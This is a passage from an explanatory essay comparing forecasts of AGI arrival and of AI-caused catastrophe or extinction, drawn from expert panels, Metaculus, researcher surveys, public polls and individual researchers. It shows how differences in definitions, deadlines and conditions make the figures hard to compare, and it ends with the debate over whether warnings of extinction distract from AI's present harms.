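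The median expert thought this would happen in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, and each group put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), and an even chance in the late 2050s. Both implied figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

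The panelists were also predicting each other's answers, because the institute asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, critics persuaded the institute to reword an earlier result for the same reason. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the institute had first presented this as the scenario's probability. The expected share and the probability can differ. Suppose an expert gives the scenario a 30 per cent chance, and expects 70 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 3 per cent to say it happened if it doesn't. That expert expects a share of about 23 per cent.

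Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". Both require a system to pass specified tests, and the second includes a test of robotics. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such thresholds have fallen from 50 years away to about five, even when robotics is included.

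Passing a list of tests is easier than outdoing strong professionals in every office job, which probably explains much of the gap between Metaculus's forecast and the panel's. But a harder definition doesn't always come with a later date. HLMI has a harder definition than the institute's AGI, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, yet the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected it by 2042. These researchers were not the panelists, and they were forecasting what would be feasible, not what would be on sale. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training in the same organisation often read the same data differently.

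With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22 per cent said AGI already exists, and another 24 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small, but the gap between these estimates and 2050 is large.

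### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

In 2022 the institute held a tournament on the dangers of the coming century. Grace and colleagues quote its median estimates of the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100: 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk. Participants thought AI was several times more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity than to drive it extinct. The first outcome includes the second, so it had to be at least as likely. If it is four times as likely, three quarters of its probability comes from disasters that leave survivors.

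High estimates of risk are more likely when the threshold for harm is lower. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years, unless people add more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost as much as Hurricane Katrina would count.

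### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote that there was more than a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to CBS News. Read literally, this is the chance that AI will be able to kill all humans, but other accounts, such as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), interpret it as the chance that AI will do so.

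Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI will kill humanity in ten years at 1 in 3, according to an NDTV headline.

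Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the highest figure, but he was estimating a different risk. He told CBS News that if people allow "a completely unfettered race" to build billions of superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%".

| Source | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
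| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | 10 years | None stated | About 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | None stated | 1 in 3 |
| Tegmark | People lose control of AI | "Next few decades" | An unrestrained race | "Way above 50%" |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | None | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
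| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Experts cited by NDTV | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 5 years | No further safeguards | 10% |

Five of the eight estimates are at or just above 10 per cent, but they cover four different events. Tegmark's figure assumes an unrestrained race, so it can't be compared with the others unless he also says how likely he thinks such a race is. If he put that at 50 per cent, his statement would imply at least a 25 per cent chance of a race leading to a loss of control, plus whatever risk remains without a race.

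Different deadlines can hide how far apart people's estimates are. Hubinger's 10 per cent is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, but his estimate covers one decade and theirs covers nearly eight. If the danger were the same in every decade, their estimate would be about 0.05 per cent per decade, roughly a two-hundredth of his, and his would grow to about 54 per cent by 2100. Constant danger is a crude assumption, since the worst years may be those in which AI first surpasses people. The superforecasters might also answer differently today.

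### One person with several honest answers

Suppose a researcher called Ana believes the following about the years up to 2100:

- There is a 50 per cent chance that companies and governments race to build superintelligence without restraint.
- In such a race, people have a 60 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI. With restraint, the chance is 10 per cent.
- If people lose control, there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies, a 30 per cent chance that people survive in misery and a 50 per cent chance that they live comfortably without any say.
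- One seventh of the chance that everyone dies falls within the next ten years.

Her overall chance of a loss of control is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35 per cent. The chance that everyone dies is a fifth of that, or 7 per cent.

| What an interviewer asks Ana | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone within ten years? | 1% |
| Will AI kill everyone by 2100? | 7% |
| Will AI cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment by 2100? | 17.5% or 35% |
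| If the race is unrestrained, will people lose control of AI? | 60% |

Ana's answer to the third question depends on whether she thinks a comfortable life in which people have no say is bad enough to meet the question's wording. She counts every loss of control if she thinks it is, and only half of them otherwise.

An interviewer can make Ana sound calm by printing only her 1 per cent estimate, or desperate by printing only the 60 per cent. Different wordings can also lead people who disagree to give the same number. If a colleague sees a 7 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, he and Ana can both say "7 per cent", though he thinks that outcome is seven times as likely as she does.

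### What the public and the experts worry about

Pollsters usually name a danger and ask how likely or worrying it is, and seldom ask people what they mean by AI risk. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Fifty-three per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for people to control. At least one in ten therefore thought a loss of control likely but not the destruction of humanity, so some of the public draw the same distinction as the specialists. But "somewhat likely" might mean 20 per cent to one person and 60 per cent to another, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans expect to die because of AI.

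Polls on the general effects of AI can also conflict. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period and found a similar share among experts, 57.5 per cent, but a much higher share among the public, 42 per cent. People who agree to join a forecasting panel may be unusually interested in technology, and the answer options may have differed, so the higher public figure doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become more hopeful.

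People rarely rank extinction first when they can choose among dangers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appears to be the study of 272 experts behind NDTV's 10 per cent, asked participants to pick the three risks that most worried them over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

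These answers are compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, because someone may think a catastrophe has a small chance of happening and still worry more about lesser, more immediate problems. "Concern" combines how likely a danger is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come, and Grace and colleagues say they can't separate likelihood from severity in their data.

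### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of AI Impacts' survey promotes fear of extinction. It also reports critics' objection that a preoccupation with speculative futures, such as extinction, distracts from problems AI already causes with discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

AI Impacts answers that half of the participants considered everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Participants who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, so people already worried about AI can't have produced the result. This is a good answer to the charge of a biased sample, but a weaker one to the complaint about wording, because people who had hardly thought about the subject may have been especially open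 to suggestion.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue for the objection after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think such speculation hampers the regulation of present harms. Their examples of its influence include a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor rejected. These examples show that the idea has reached politicians, but not that it has displaced other concerns. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, also protects fundamental rights.

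In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three online experiments, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

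This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. It applies less to institutions, which do have fixed budgets. Voters may care as much as ever about biased hiring software while a parliamentary committee spends its only hearing of the year on extinction. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and news coverage before and after warnings such as those of September 2026.
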